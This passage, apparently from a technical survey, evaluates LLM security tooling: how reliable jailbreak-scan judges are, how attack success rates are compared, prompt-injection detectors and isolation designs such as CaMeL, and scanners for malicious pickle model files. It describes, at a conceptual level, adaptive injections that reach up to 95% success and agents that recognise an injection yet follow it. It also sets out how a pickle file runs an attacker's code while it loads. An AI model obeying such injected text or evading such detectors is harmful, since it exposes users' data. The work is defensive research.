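| Misleading: false claims | 2% | 94% |
| MalwareGen: requests for malicious code | 21% | 95% |
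| Divergence: endless repetition that may dislodge training text | 37% | 100% |
| Topic: controversial subjects | 51% | 60% |
| TAP: jailbreaks refined by a model | 82% | 75% |
| Leak Replay: recall of training text | 88% | 79% |

Much of Grok's lead comes from the first three rows. Without them, the averages are about 81% and 88%, which cuts the gap from 17 points to 7. The 2% accuracy is probably the result of the garak rule and the verifier using opposite definitions of success rather than careless judging, since reversing every label would raise it to 98%.

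Replacing the few worst evaluators with Grok raised overall accuracy to about 82% for an extra $0.15 per scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements. Replacing all 22 cost an extra $5.25 and lowered accuracy slightly, because fixed rules did better than Grok in four categories. These accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same replies to choose the replacements and to measure the gain. A majority vote of three model judges did no better than Grok alone.

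The paper reports that vulnerability scores can vary by up to 33 points in either direction. The researchers calculated this range by taking the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed in each category, then adding it to and subtracting it from Grok's ASR. They did not observe an ASR move that far, and the real shift could be much smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The largest interval should also be wider than 33 points, since Grok's 60% accuracy on Topic implies about 40 points in either direction.

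### Can one model check another?

GPT-5.2 is also an evaluator and may make the same mistakes as Grok, which would make Grok appear more accurate than it is. Erez and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5.2's labels with human labels on 200 randomly chosen replies. The two sets of labels matched for 93% of the replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-5.2 counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four successful ones.

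That is a decent result from a small test. The paper's first author was the only human annotator, so the test did not measure whether two people would agree. The 200 replies covered 25 categories, an average of eight each, which is too few to validate GPT-5.2 on any single category. Half of GPT-5.2's mistakes were in two categories, encoded text and ANSI Escape, which tries to make a model print control codes for a terminal.

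If GPT-5.2 mislabels 7% of replies, correcting its mistakes could at worst lower Grok's score by 7 points and raise garak's by 7, cutting Grok's lead from 17 points to about 3. The mistakes are unlikely to have all favoured Grok, so the lead is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

The two studies are not independent, since both come from Fujitsu and Omer Hofman and Roman Vainshtein co-wrote both. Other work, including Microsoft's measurements, supports the broader finding. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested automated judges against 596 human-labelled replies and found that two types of judge failed in opposite ways.

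The 72% figure also describes an older version of garak. Its developers now grade many of their evaluators against labelled replies and publish the results, as garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains, although some evaluators still have no grade. Language models produced some of the labels, so this grading partly shares the problem that Erez and colleagues faced.

### Why success rates from different scans are hard to compare

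*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences in attack success rate (ASR), such as 10% for one model and 20% for another, often don't support conclusions about which model is safer, because the tests measured different things or measured them badly. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* says that the choice of prompts and the definitions of an attempt and a success can shift the ASR by 50 points or more.

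The definition of an attempt can by itself change the ASR substantially. Suppose each reply has an independent 10% chance of being harmful, and the scanner collects five replies per prompt. The ASR is 10% if each reply counts as an attempt, but 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, if each prompt counts as one attempt that succeeds when at least one reply is harmful.

Scanners also need a rule for replies that the evaluator cannot judge. In a scan of 100 attacks with 20 successes, 60 failures and 20 unjudged replies, treating the unjudged ones as failures gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. *Scoring attacks*, part of the documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit for building agents, leaves them out, which would give 25%. If all the unjudged attacks had succeeded, the real figure would be 40%. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, argue that the most evasive and severe replies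 are the ones evaluators fail to judge. Recording them as failures therefore hides some of the worst results, so it is safer to report unjudged replies separately.

Scores within one scan are hard to compare too. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but scores from different probes have no common scale. A model will score higher on a probe made up of crude attacks than on one made up of clever attacks.

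To give users a baseline, garak's developers run the probes on a reference group of recent models. The Z-score in garak's *Calibration* is the target's pass rate minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the company's assistant resists 60% of attacks, and the reference models average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, its Z-score is +1. That's better than most of the reference models, but 40% of the attacks still work. The developers update the group from time to time, which makes old and new Z-scores hard to compare.

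### What a clean scan shows

Suppose a scan sends the assistant 100 prompts and reports no successful attacks. If the prompts were independent samples of one kind of attack and the evaluator made no mistakes, the tester could be 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than 3% of the time. If the evaluator catches only 70% of successes, the limit rises to about 4.2%. Even a 3% success rate is a risk, because an attacker can keep trying.

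The calculation applies only to attacks like the ones in the scan. A scanner mostly uses published techniques, while an attacker can study the assistant and invent new ones. Nvidia runs garak on its models before release, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 0% for open-ended testing by outsiders, because cataloguing known weaknesses is no substitute for having experts look for unfamiliar risks.

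A clean scan may also have missed an important part of the system. For example, prompts typed into the chat box don't test what happens when the assistant reads a malicious email, searches the customer database and sends a message. Scanners generally have difficulty testing agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, a hands-on test, found PyRIT strong at multi-turn attacks and logging but limited at tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long periods.

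A confirmed successful attack is more informative than a clean result. One reply containing a real customer's record proves that the assistant can leak data, whatever the attack success rate. Testers should therefore read the replies marked as successes and a sample of those marked as failures, since a weak evaluator can miss real leaks.

### Regression tests with a fixed evaluator

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that a company may not need an accurate attack success rate. It may only want to know whether last week's update made the assistant worse, and an imperfect evaluator can be good enough for that kind of regression test.

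Let p be the real share of attacks that succeed. The evaluator has a true-positive rate r and a false-positive rate f, so the scanner will report, on average:

Reported ASR = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If r and f stay the same, the change in the reported ASR between two versions is (r − f) times the real change. For example, an evaluator might catch 90% of successes (r = 0.9) and wrongly flag 20% of failures (f = 0.2). If an update raises the real rate from 5% to 15%, the reported rate rises from 23.5% to 30.5%. Both reported rates are far too high, but the increase correctly shows that the assistant has become less secure.

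For this to work, the company has to keep the prompts, the number of replies and the evaluator the same. It should also use the same version of the scanner, because an update may alter the attacks. PyRIT gives each evaluator configuration an identifier, which changes with the model's name, its instructions or its temperature (a setting that controls randomness). The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT works in automated build pipelines, so a company can run the same test after every update.

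The update itself can still change r and f. Suppose the old assistant refused with "I'm sorry" and the new one says "That isn't something I'll do." A rule that searches for "sorry" will count the new refusals as successful attacks, and the ASR will rise although security hasn't changed. When the ASR changes, testers should read the replies whose labels changed. They can do this with garak's reports, which contain every prompt, reply and score.

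A model-based evaluator handles new wording better, but the provider may update the model without renaming it. PyRIT's identifier would then stay the same even though the evaluator behaved differently. To catch this, the company can keep a few hundred replies that people have labelled and run the evaluator on them before each test.

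## Defences that work while the system runs

A scan can show that the company's assistant follows instructions hidden in emails, but it doesn't stop the next malicious email. Three kinds of defence can help block such an attack while the assistant is running. A detector estimates whether the email contains an injection. A rule-based guardrail checks the model's inputs, outputs or tool calls against conditions the company has set. A system design restricts what any email can cause, so the assistant can't forward customer records even if the model generates a tool call to do so.

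### Detectors that classify text

Most detectors are small language models fine-tuned on examples of harmless and malicious text. The detector scores each text from 0 to 1, and the application drops the text or raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is an open classifier for detecting prompt injections. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first Prompt Guard tried to catch any text that might turn an agent away from its goal, and raised too many false alarms. "Forward this to accounts" in an email can be an attack or an ordinary request, depending on what the user wanted, and a classifier can't determine that from the text alone. Meta therefore narrowed version 2 to explicit techniques, such as telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. On Meta's private English test set, version 2 caught 97.5% of attacks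 at a 1% false-positive rate, up from 21.2% for the first version. The test set covers the same explicit techniques, so this result is weak evidence of how well version 2 detects subtler injections.

LLM Guard is a package of separate scanners for prompts and replies. Its injection scanner uses a classifier called ProtectAI v2, according to Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*. AppSec Santa's *LLM Guard* reports that Protect AI no longer maintains the package, but the classifier appears in two of the tests below.

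A large general-purpose model can also act as a detector. AlignmentCheck, an experimental part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, uses a model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. If an employee asks for a summary of an email and the agent prepares to send customer records, AlignmentCheck should detect the change of goal even if the email looked harmless. It is much slower than a small classifier.

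### Guardrails that apply rules

Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails works as a proxy between the user and the model. Developers write rules in Colang, a language for describing how a conversation may proceed, according to *NeMo Guardrails* (2023). Nvidia's *Guardrail Types* lists five places where the rules, or "rails", can apply:

- Input rails check what the user types.
- Retrieval rails filter documents before the model reads them.
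- Dialog rails control the course of a conversation.
- Execution rails check tool calls, their arguments and their results.
- Output rails check the reply before the user sees it.

Execution rails are the most useful for the email assistant. The company could write one that blocks any message containing customer records from going to an outside address. The wording of the malicious email wouldn't matter, because the rule checks only the action. But it would also stop an account manager from sending a customer their own records, and it wouldn't cover a leak through a web link. A rail can also call a classifier or a language model, but then it makes the same mistakes as any other detector.

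LlamaFirewall includes CodeShield, a rule-based check that searches new code written by agents for insecure patterns. On a hand-labelled set, 96% of its warnings were correct and it found 79% of the insecure code.

### What two layers achieved in Meta's test

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which tool results can contain attack text. They scanned recorded runs of ten models instead of running new agents, and counted an attack as stopped if a detector flagged the run.

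| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

The second layer clearly helped. If the two detectors' misses had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 1.2%, so some attacks probably got past both. Agents also completed about 10% fewer tasks with the two layers in place. All the recorded attacks used a single template, which the researchers acknowledge is a narrow test.

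### How Liu tested detectors inside agents

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, asked whether benchmark scores predict how well a detector screens an agent's tool outputs. The study covered fifteen detectors and two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, acting as judges. The judges received the user's request as well as the tool output, while the detectors normally received only the output.

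The harmless examples came from AgentDojo's answer key, which gives the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu replayed those calls without a language model or an attack, which produced 339 outputs that were necessarily harmless.

To make malicious examples, Liu put attack text everywhere AgentDojo allows it and replayed the same calls. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. A search for the attack text would have missed some long passages because AgentDojo reformats them. The main test set had 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs.

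The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Replaying its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu added instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write. This gave 584 injected outputs.

BIPIA, the third benchmark, inserts attacks into emails, tables and programming answers. Liu used 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected texts from it. Much of this text reads like ordinary documents, whereas AgentDojo and τ-bench return structured records with field names and values.

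The first two results columns below use each detector's default threshold. The other three give the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of the task's harmless outputs.

| Detector or judge | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | TPR, AgentDojo | TPR, τ-bench | TPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
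| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
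| TestSavant-L | 3.2% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 34.0% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
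| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections, but it also flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs in that test set. One false alarm was a message confirming that a password had changed.

ProtectAI v2, the classifier in LLM Guard, flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails. A company that tested it on emails alone would greatly underestimate how often it interrupts an agent.

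Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent benchmarks and raised almost no false alarms. Its perfect score on τ-bench probably overstates its ability, because Liu put the attack commands inside product names, where they are fairly easy to spot. Another detector might have scored higher if the attacks had been in customer reviews.

Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two tests rank the detectors identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For detection, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so the two benchmarks agreed on which of two detectors was better only about half the time. Between the two agent benchmarks, τ was 0.28 for detection but 0.67 for false-positive rates, so a detector that interrupts one agent too often will probably do the same to another.

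Small differences in the table deserve little weight. A 1% FPR allows only five false alarms among 585 harmless outputs, so a few odd outputs can move the threshold a lot. The 95% interval for the Llama judge on AgentDojo runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu also set the thresholds on the same harmless examples used for scoring, which helps every detector. But PIGuard's interval on AgentDojo is only 0.0% to 4.4%, so chance can't explain its steep drop.

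### What the detectors had trained on

Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. The data included none of the attacks in the test half, which are the only ones the table uses. PIGuard was therefore tested on attacks that were not in its training data but were very similar to ones that were.

A second comparison suggests that training on an attack's wording isn't enough for a detector to catch it. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside τ-bench outputs, it caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the rest. Horizon-Labs, by contrast, had trained on attacks planted in documents and tool responses, and the audit found no text from the three benchmarks' attacks in the five agent-related datasets used to train it.

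Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. This is plausible, but only two of the fifteen detectors have enough published data to audit, and the audit could find only exact copies, so it would have missed paraphrased attacks. The comparison of seen and unseen attacks includes only nine unseen ones. Prompt Guard 2 did fairly well on both agent benchmarks, although its documentation doesn't mention training on agent data. A stronger test would train the same detector twice on the same attacks, presented in a different form each time.

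Developers' own scores can have the same weakness. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports that its detector caught 99.9% of the Russian prompt injections in a test set, and that at least 27.1% of that set overlaps the detector's training data. Disclosing the overlap makes the score much easier to interpret.

Detection rates also vary with the kind of attack. Some BIPIA injections contain instructions for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of them, the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. The Qwen judge caught most of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that change how the model answers the user's question. Its instructions were about unwanted actions and tasks, so different instructions might have helped.

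### The best detector changes with the test set

Akinrele and Gowda reached a similar conclusion with different material in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). They trained several detectors, from simple word-counting models to fine-tuned language models, on 694 prompts and tested them on three outside datasets. They also tested LLM Guard without retraining it.

One dataset paired real injections with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. A word-counting model had the best overall score on this dataset, but at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) it caught 23% of attacks, while DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, caught 35%. LLM Guard caught no attacks at a 1% FPR and 0.3% of them at a 5% FPR. On a larger set of conventional injections, LLM Guard caught 33% at a 5% FPR, more than the two leading models that Akinrele and Gowda compared it with.

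The zero is less precise than it looks, because the difficult dataset has only 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% false positive rate allows just three false alarms. A 5% rate allows about sixteen, and the result is nearly as bad, so a few unusual prompts don't fully explain it. The study used standalone prompts instead of tool outputs, and its first outside dataset tests harmful requests in general. The study supports Liu's warning about rankings but doesn't show which detector would suit an agent.

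### How false alarms add up

Suppose the company's agents read 100,000 tool outputs in a month, and 100 of them contain injections. The detector has a 1% false positive rate and a 70% true positive rate, about what Prompt Guard 2 achieved on AgentDojo.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected outputs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless outputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 70 of the 1,069 alerts, about one in fifteen, are real. For half the alerts to be real, the FPR would have to fall to 0.07% with no loss of detection. Liu's tests are too small to confirm a rate that low. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, but even if those outputs were independent samples, its true FPR could be as high as 0.9%.

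An agent usually reads several outputs in one task, and a single false alarm may be enough to stop it. If each harmless output has an independent chance f of a false alarm, the chance that a task with n outputs has at least one is:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector checks each output with a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 4.9% for a task with five outputs, 18% for one with 20 and 63% for one with 100. A detector that is tolerable for short tasks may therefore be useless for an agent that runs for hours.

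The formula fits Liu's AgentDojo result quite well. The tasks there average 3.5 outputs, so ProtectAI v2, with its 30.1% FPR, should stop about 71% of them, and it stopped 69.1%. On τ-bench, the formula overestimates the share of tasks stopped, predicting 92% when the observed figure was 80.3%. False alarms there probably cluster in certain tasks because similar records trigger them repeatedly.

A company can reduce the harm from false alarms by choosing what happens after an alert. Dropping a harmless email may ruin a summary, while sending it to a slower model for a second check only adds a delay. A person could review the remaining alerts, but a reviewer who sees fourteen false alarms for every real one is likely to stop reading carefully.

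### Models that spot an injection and still follow it

The benchmarks above mostly use attacks that researchers wrote. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected most of their attacks from live websites. Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages, 32,187 of which contain injections that a deployed browser agent encountered. The two pages in a pair are the same except for the injection, so a detector can't score well just by learning that attacks appear on certain kinds of site.

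The researchers tested how well sixteen general-purpose and specialised models could identify the injections. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance of precision and recall but flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless pages, depending on the page format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.8% to 4.8% of harmless pages but missed more attacks than GPT-6 Astra.

Chen and colleagues trained a small detector of their own that did better than all sixteen, with an FPR of 1.35% on HTML pages. But they trained it on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark, so it had the same advantage as PIGuard on BIPIA. The benchmark may also favour detectors in general, because it included a live page only if a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases flagged it and at least four of six votes from three language models confirmed the injection. Attacks that current models don't notice would rarely have been included.

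Fifteen of the models also carried out ordinary user tasks on the attacked pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the separate detection test. This percentage is a share of the injections followed, so it doesn't measure how often models follow injections they recognise. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 1.97%.

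Some of those flags are weak evidence that a model recognised an attack, since Claude Haiku 4.5 also flagged more than two-thirds of harmless Markdown pages. Even so, a model that detects attacks well isn't necessarily a safe agent. The result also supports using a separate check, because a model asked to look for attacks may find one that it would obey while doing another task.

Chen and colleagues then tested an automated attacker that had up to 64 attempts at each task and could revise the injection after every failure. Across seven agents, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the revised ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. For GPT-5.5, the attack success rate rose from 0.49% to 65.23%.

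Sonnet 5's low starting rate of 2.05% seems to conflict with its 19.74% in the earlier test, probably because the two tests defined success differently. In the adaptive test, an attack had to reach a set goal to count as a success, while in the earlier one a model judged whether the agent had followed the injection.

These figures describe agents, so they can't simply be subtracted from a detector's TPR, but they show how misleading fixed attacks can be. All of Liu's attacks were fixed rather than adapted to the detector under test, so the study treats its detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates don't have this problem because they involve no attacker.

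### Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

A system's design can protect it even when an attack goes undetected. The simplest measure is least privilege, giving the assistant only the access its task requires. For example, an assistant that summarises mail doesn't need to search the whole customer database. Sandboxing confines any code the assistant runs to an isolated environment, so the code can't reach other files or the company network.

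These measures reduce the damage, but instructions in an email can still cause the agent to misuse the access that remains. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways to approach this.

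| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | The choice of action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | The content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for the attacker's own document |
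| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text but has no tools | The values that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The first step, such as a database query |

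CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to their manager. A planning model that sees only this request writes a short program:

1. Fetch the morning's mail.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise it.
3. Send the result to the manager.

The quarantined model reads the malicious email but can't call any tools. The program has no step that forwards messages to an outsider, and nothing in the email can add one.

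The email could still influence the summary, so CaMeL also tracks the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each value carries labels recording where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. The policy can stop the message if the summary contains a salary that the manager has no right to see, but it would not stop a false statement that its rules permit.

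### How well isolation works

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to others. They adapted AgentDojo to such systems and tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with it.

Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for almost all of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its result. But the adaptive attacks of Chen and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.5 on most tasks, so the benchmark result isn't good evidence that the model can do without isolation.

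Every attack that still worked exploited the boundary between agents. One agent handled a malicious text safely as data, but the coordinator then copied the text into its instructions to another agent, which treated them as trusted. Securing each agent separately is therefore not enough. Once Peters-Gill and colleagues began sending instructions and data through separate channels, none of the attacks succeeded.

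On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL's isolation lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, which makes unexpected results hard to handle. These tests ran without any data policies, so they measured the effect of separating planning from reading, not the protection that the labels add.

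*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses mathematical proof instead of test attacks. The method compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing about the user's data beyond what the reference agent would already reveal. For example, an assistant may be allowed to send an employee's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing extra, because a genuine request would have worked too. But the assistant is not relatively secure if an injection can also obtain a password reset code, which the reference agent would not reveal.

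The main theorem concerns a "fence", a rule that withdraws tools. If, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use, injections can't add leaks. A computer has checked the proof. It assumes, among other things, that a trusted program carries out a fixed plan and that each injection triggers a single call. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every step, or attacks that cause harm without leaking data.

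The fence suits an assistant that only summarises mail, but it would also stop the assistant from replying to an email it had just read. This is not a failure under the proof's definition of security. Dongol notes that a system that denies every call is secure by that definition.

Asking the user for approval keeps more functions available, but its safety depends on what the user approves. If an employee approves the send tool in general, an injected message could use up that approval before the intended one goes out. Approving the exact text and recipient is much safer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions anyway.

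### Detectors as one layer

The best argument for detectors is practical. A company can add one without changing its agent or model, and a small detector is cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that theirs costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general-purpose models. A detector also works with agents whose tasks nobody can plan in advance. An assistant investigating a software fault, for example, has to read one file to determine which to open next. Even an imperfect detector stops some crude attacks, and its alerts can warn the company of attempted attacks.

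The argument for relying on system design is that an attacker can't make an assistant use a tool it doesn't have, however many times they reword an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend restricting agents to narrower tasks. The evidence favours relying on system design wherever a successful attack would do serious harm. A detector that catches 70% of fixed attacks, and probably fewer of those adapted to evade it, shouldn't be the only protection for the customer database.

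For the company's assistant, this means first deciding which actions an email may trigger. The assistant can summarise emails without a send tool. For replies, it can follow a fixed plan, with the employee approving the exact message. An execution rail can limit the recipients, and a detector can then screen incoming text, using a threshold the company has calibrated on its own tool outputs.

Falsified summaries remain a problem because an email that changes the account number in a summarised invoice needs no forbidden tool, and isolation doesn't prevent it. The Qwen judge's score of 1% on attacks that alter an answer suggests that detectors are unreliable here too. Staff should therefore check payment details against a source other than the email before acting on them.

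## Checking model files and recording where they came from

The company's engineers downloaded their assistant's model from a public repository. If an attacker has tampered with the file, loading it could give the attacker control of an engineer's computer before the assistant reads any email. Engineers can check a model file for hidden code, use a digital signature to confirm who published it, and record the data and software used to build it.

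### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is a Python format for saving objects. It became popular for sharing models because it can store almost anything. A pickle file contains instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Some create numbers or lists, while others import a function from a software library and call it.

Honest developers need these calls. For example, a file may call a library function that reads the model's parameters into memory. But Python lets the file call almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer. An attack then goes as follows:

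1. An engineer asks a machine-learning library, such as PyTorch, to load the model.
2. The library passes the pickle instructions to Python.
3. Python imports the function that the attacker chose and runs it.
4. Python finishes building the model, which may work normally afterwards.

The damage happens while the model loads, so testing its answers afterwards is too late. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, that steal passwords or open a remote connection for the attacker.

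Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only the model's parameters. The code that turns them into a working model comes from a library the engineer has already installed. A safetensors file has no instruction for calling a function, so using this format protects better than scanning a pickle file. GGUF, a format for running language models efficiently, also holds data instead of instructions.

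But pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier one covers repositories of any age, but they suggest that new models use pickle much less, while many older pickle models remain in use. Publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the repository, so engineers should check which file their software loads.

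### Scanners and restricted loaders

Engineers who have to use a pickle file can choose between three kinds of protection:

- Static scanners read the instructions without carrying them out and report suspicious ones. Examples are PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, ModelScan and Fickling.
- Dynamic scanners, such as ModelTracer, load the file and watch what it does. Any malicious code runs during the scan, so it should take place on an isolated machine.
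- Restricted loaders build the model but refuse to run functions that they don't permit. PyTorch's weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, is one example, and PickleBall is another.

Tools that scan model files mostly rely on lists of functions. A denylist blocks only functions known to be dangerous. It tends to miss attacks, because nobody can list every harmful function and attackers can get around the list. An allowlist blocks everything except functions known to be safe, which tends to cause false alarms because machine-learning libraries contain many harmless functions missing from the list. ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist and PickleScan combines the two.

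Even a perfect list would leave some cases undecided, because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. For example, YOLO image-recognition models use a general Python function that looks up part of an object by name, and an attacker could use the same function. A scanner that checks only the function's name has to either flag all of these models or trust every use of the function.

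False alarms can also lead people to turn off a protection. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model would not load in PyTorch's weights-only mode with its default allowlist. The developers of Flair, a text-processing library, disabled the mode so that their models would load. An engineer who loads a model through Flair therefore loses the protection, perhaps without knowing it.

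### How PickleBall tailors an allowlist

PickleBall makes a separate allowlist for each library, since a harmless model should need only the functions its own library uses. It analyses the library's source code, starting with the model's definition and following every type of object the model can contain. This produces a list of functions that a file may import and a shorter list of those it may call.

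PickleBall then enforces both lists while the model loads. If the file imports a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets harmless models load even if they contain leftover training information that PickleBall's analysis missed.

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with three other tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models.

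| Tool | Method | Harmless models flagged or blocked | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scan, denylist | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic scan, denylist | 0% | 47.6% |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Restricted loader, one allowlist | 37.7% | 0% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader, allowlist for each library | 20.2% | 0% |

The denylists missed attacks and the allowlists blocked harmless models. PickleBall's usefulness depends heavily on the library. Of the 51 harmless models it blocked, 44 were YOLO models, many of which use inconsistent names for their functions. It loaded 96% of the harmless models that weren't YOLO models. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to generate a policy for a library, but the researchers first had to edit the code of five of the 16 libraries by hand.

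PickleBall's perfect detection score is less impressive than it looks, because almost all the malicious models were ones that earlier scanning studies had found on Hugging Face, and none was designed to defeat PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues accept that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, though they knew of no such attack. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 models labelled malicious was harmless, so blocking it was a false alarm.

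### How DITTO examines what a function does

DITTO is a static scanner that looks at how a file uses a function as well as at the function's name. It works in four steps:

1. DITTO has the machine-learning library open the file in the usual way and intercepts the pickle instructions before Python can run them.
2. It simulates the instructions, recording each risky import or call instead of carrying it out.
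3. It discards routine steps and keeps those connected to the risky ones. This shortens the record by 89% on average.
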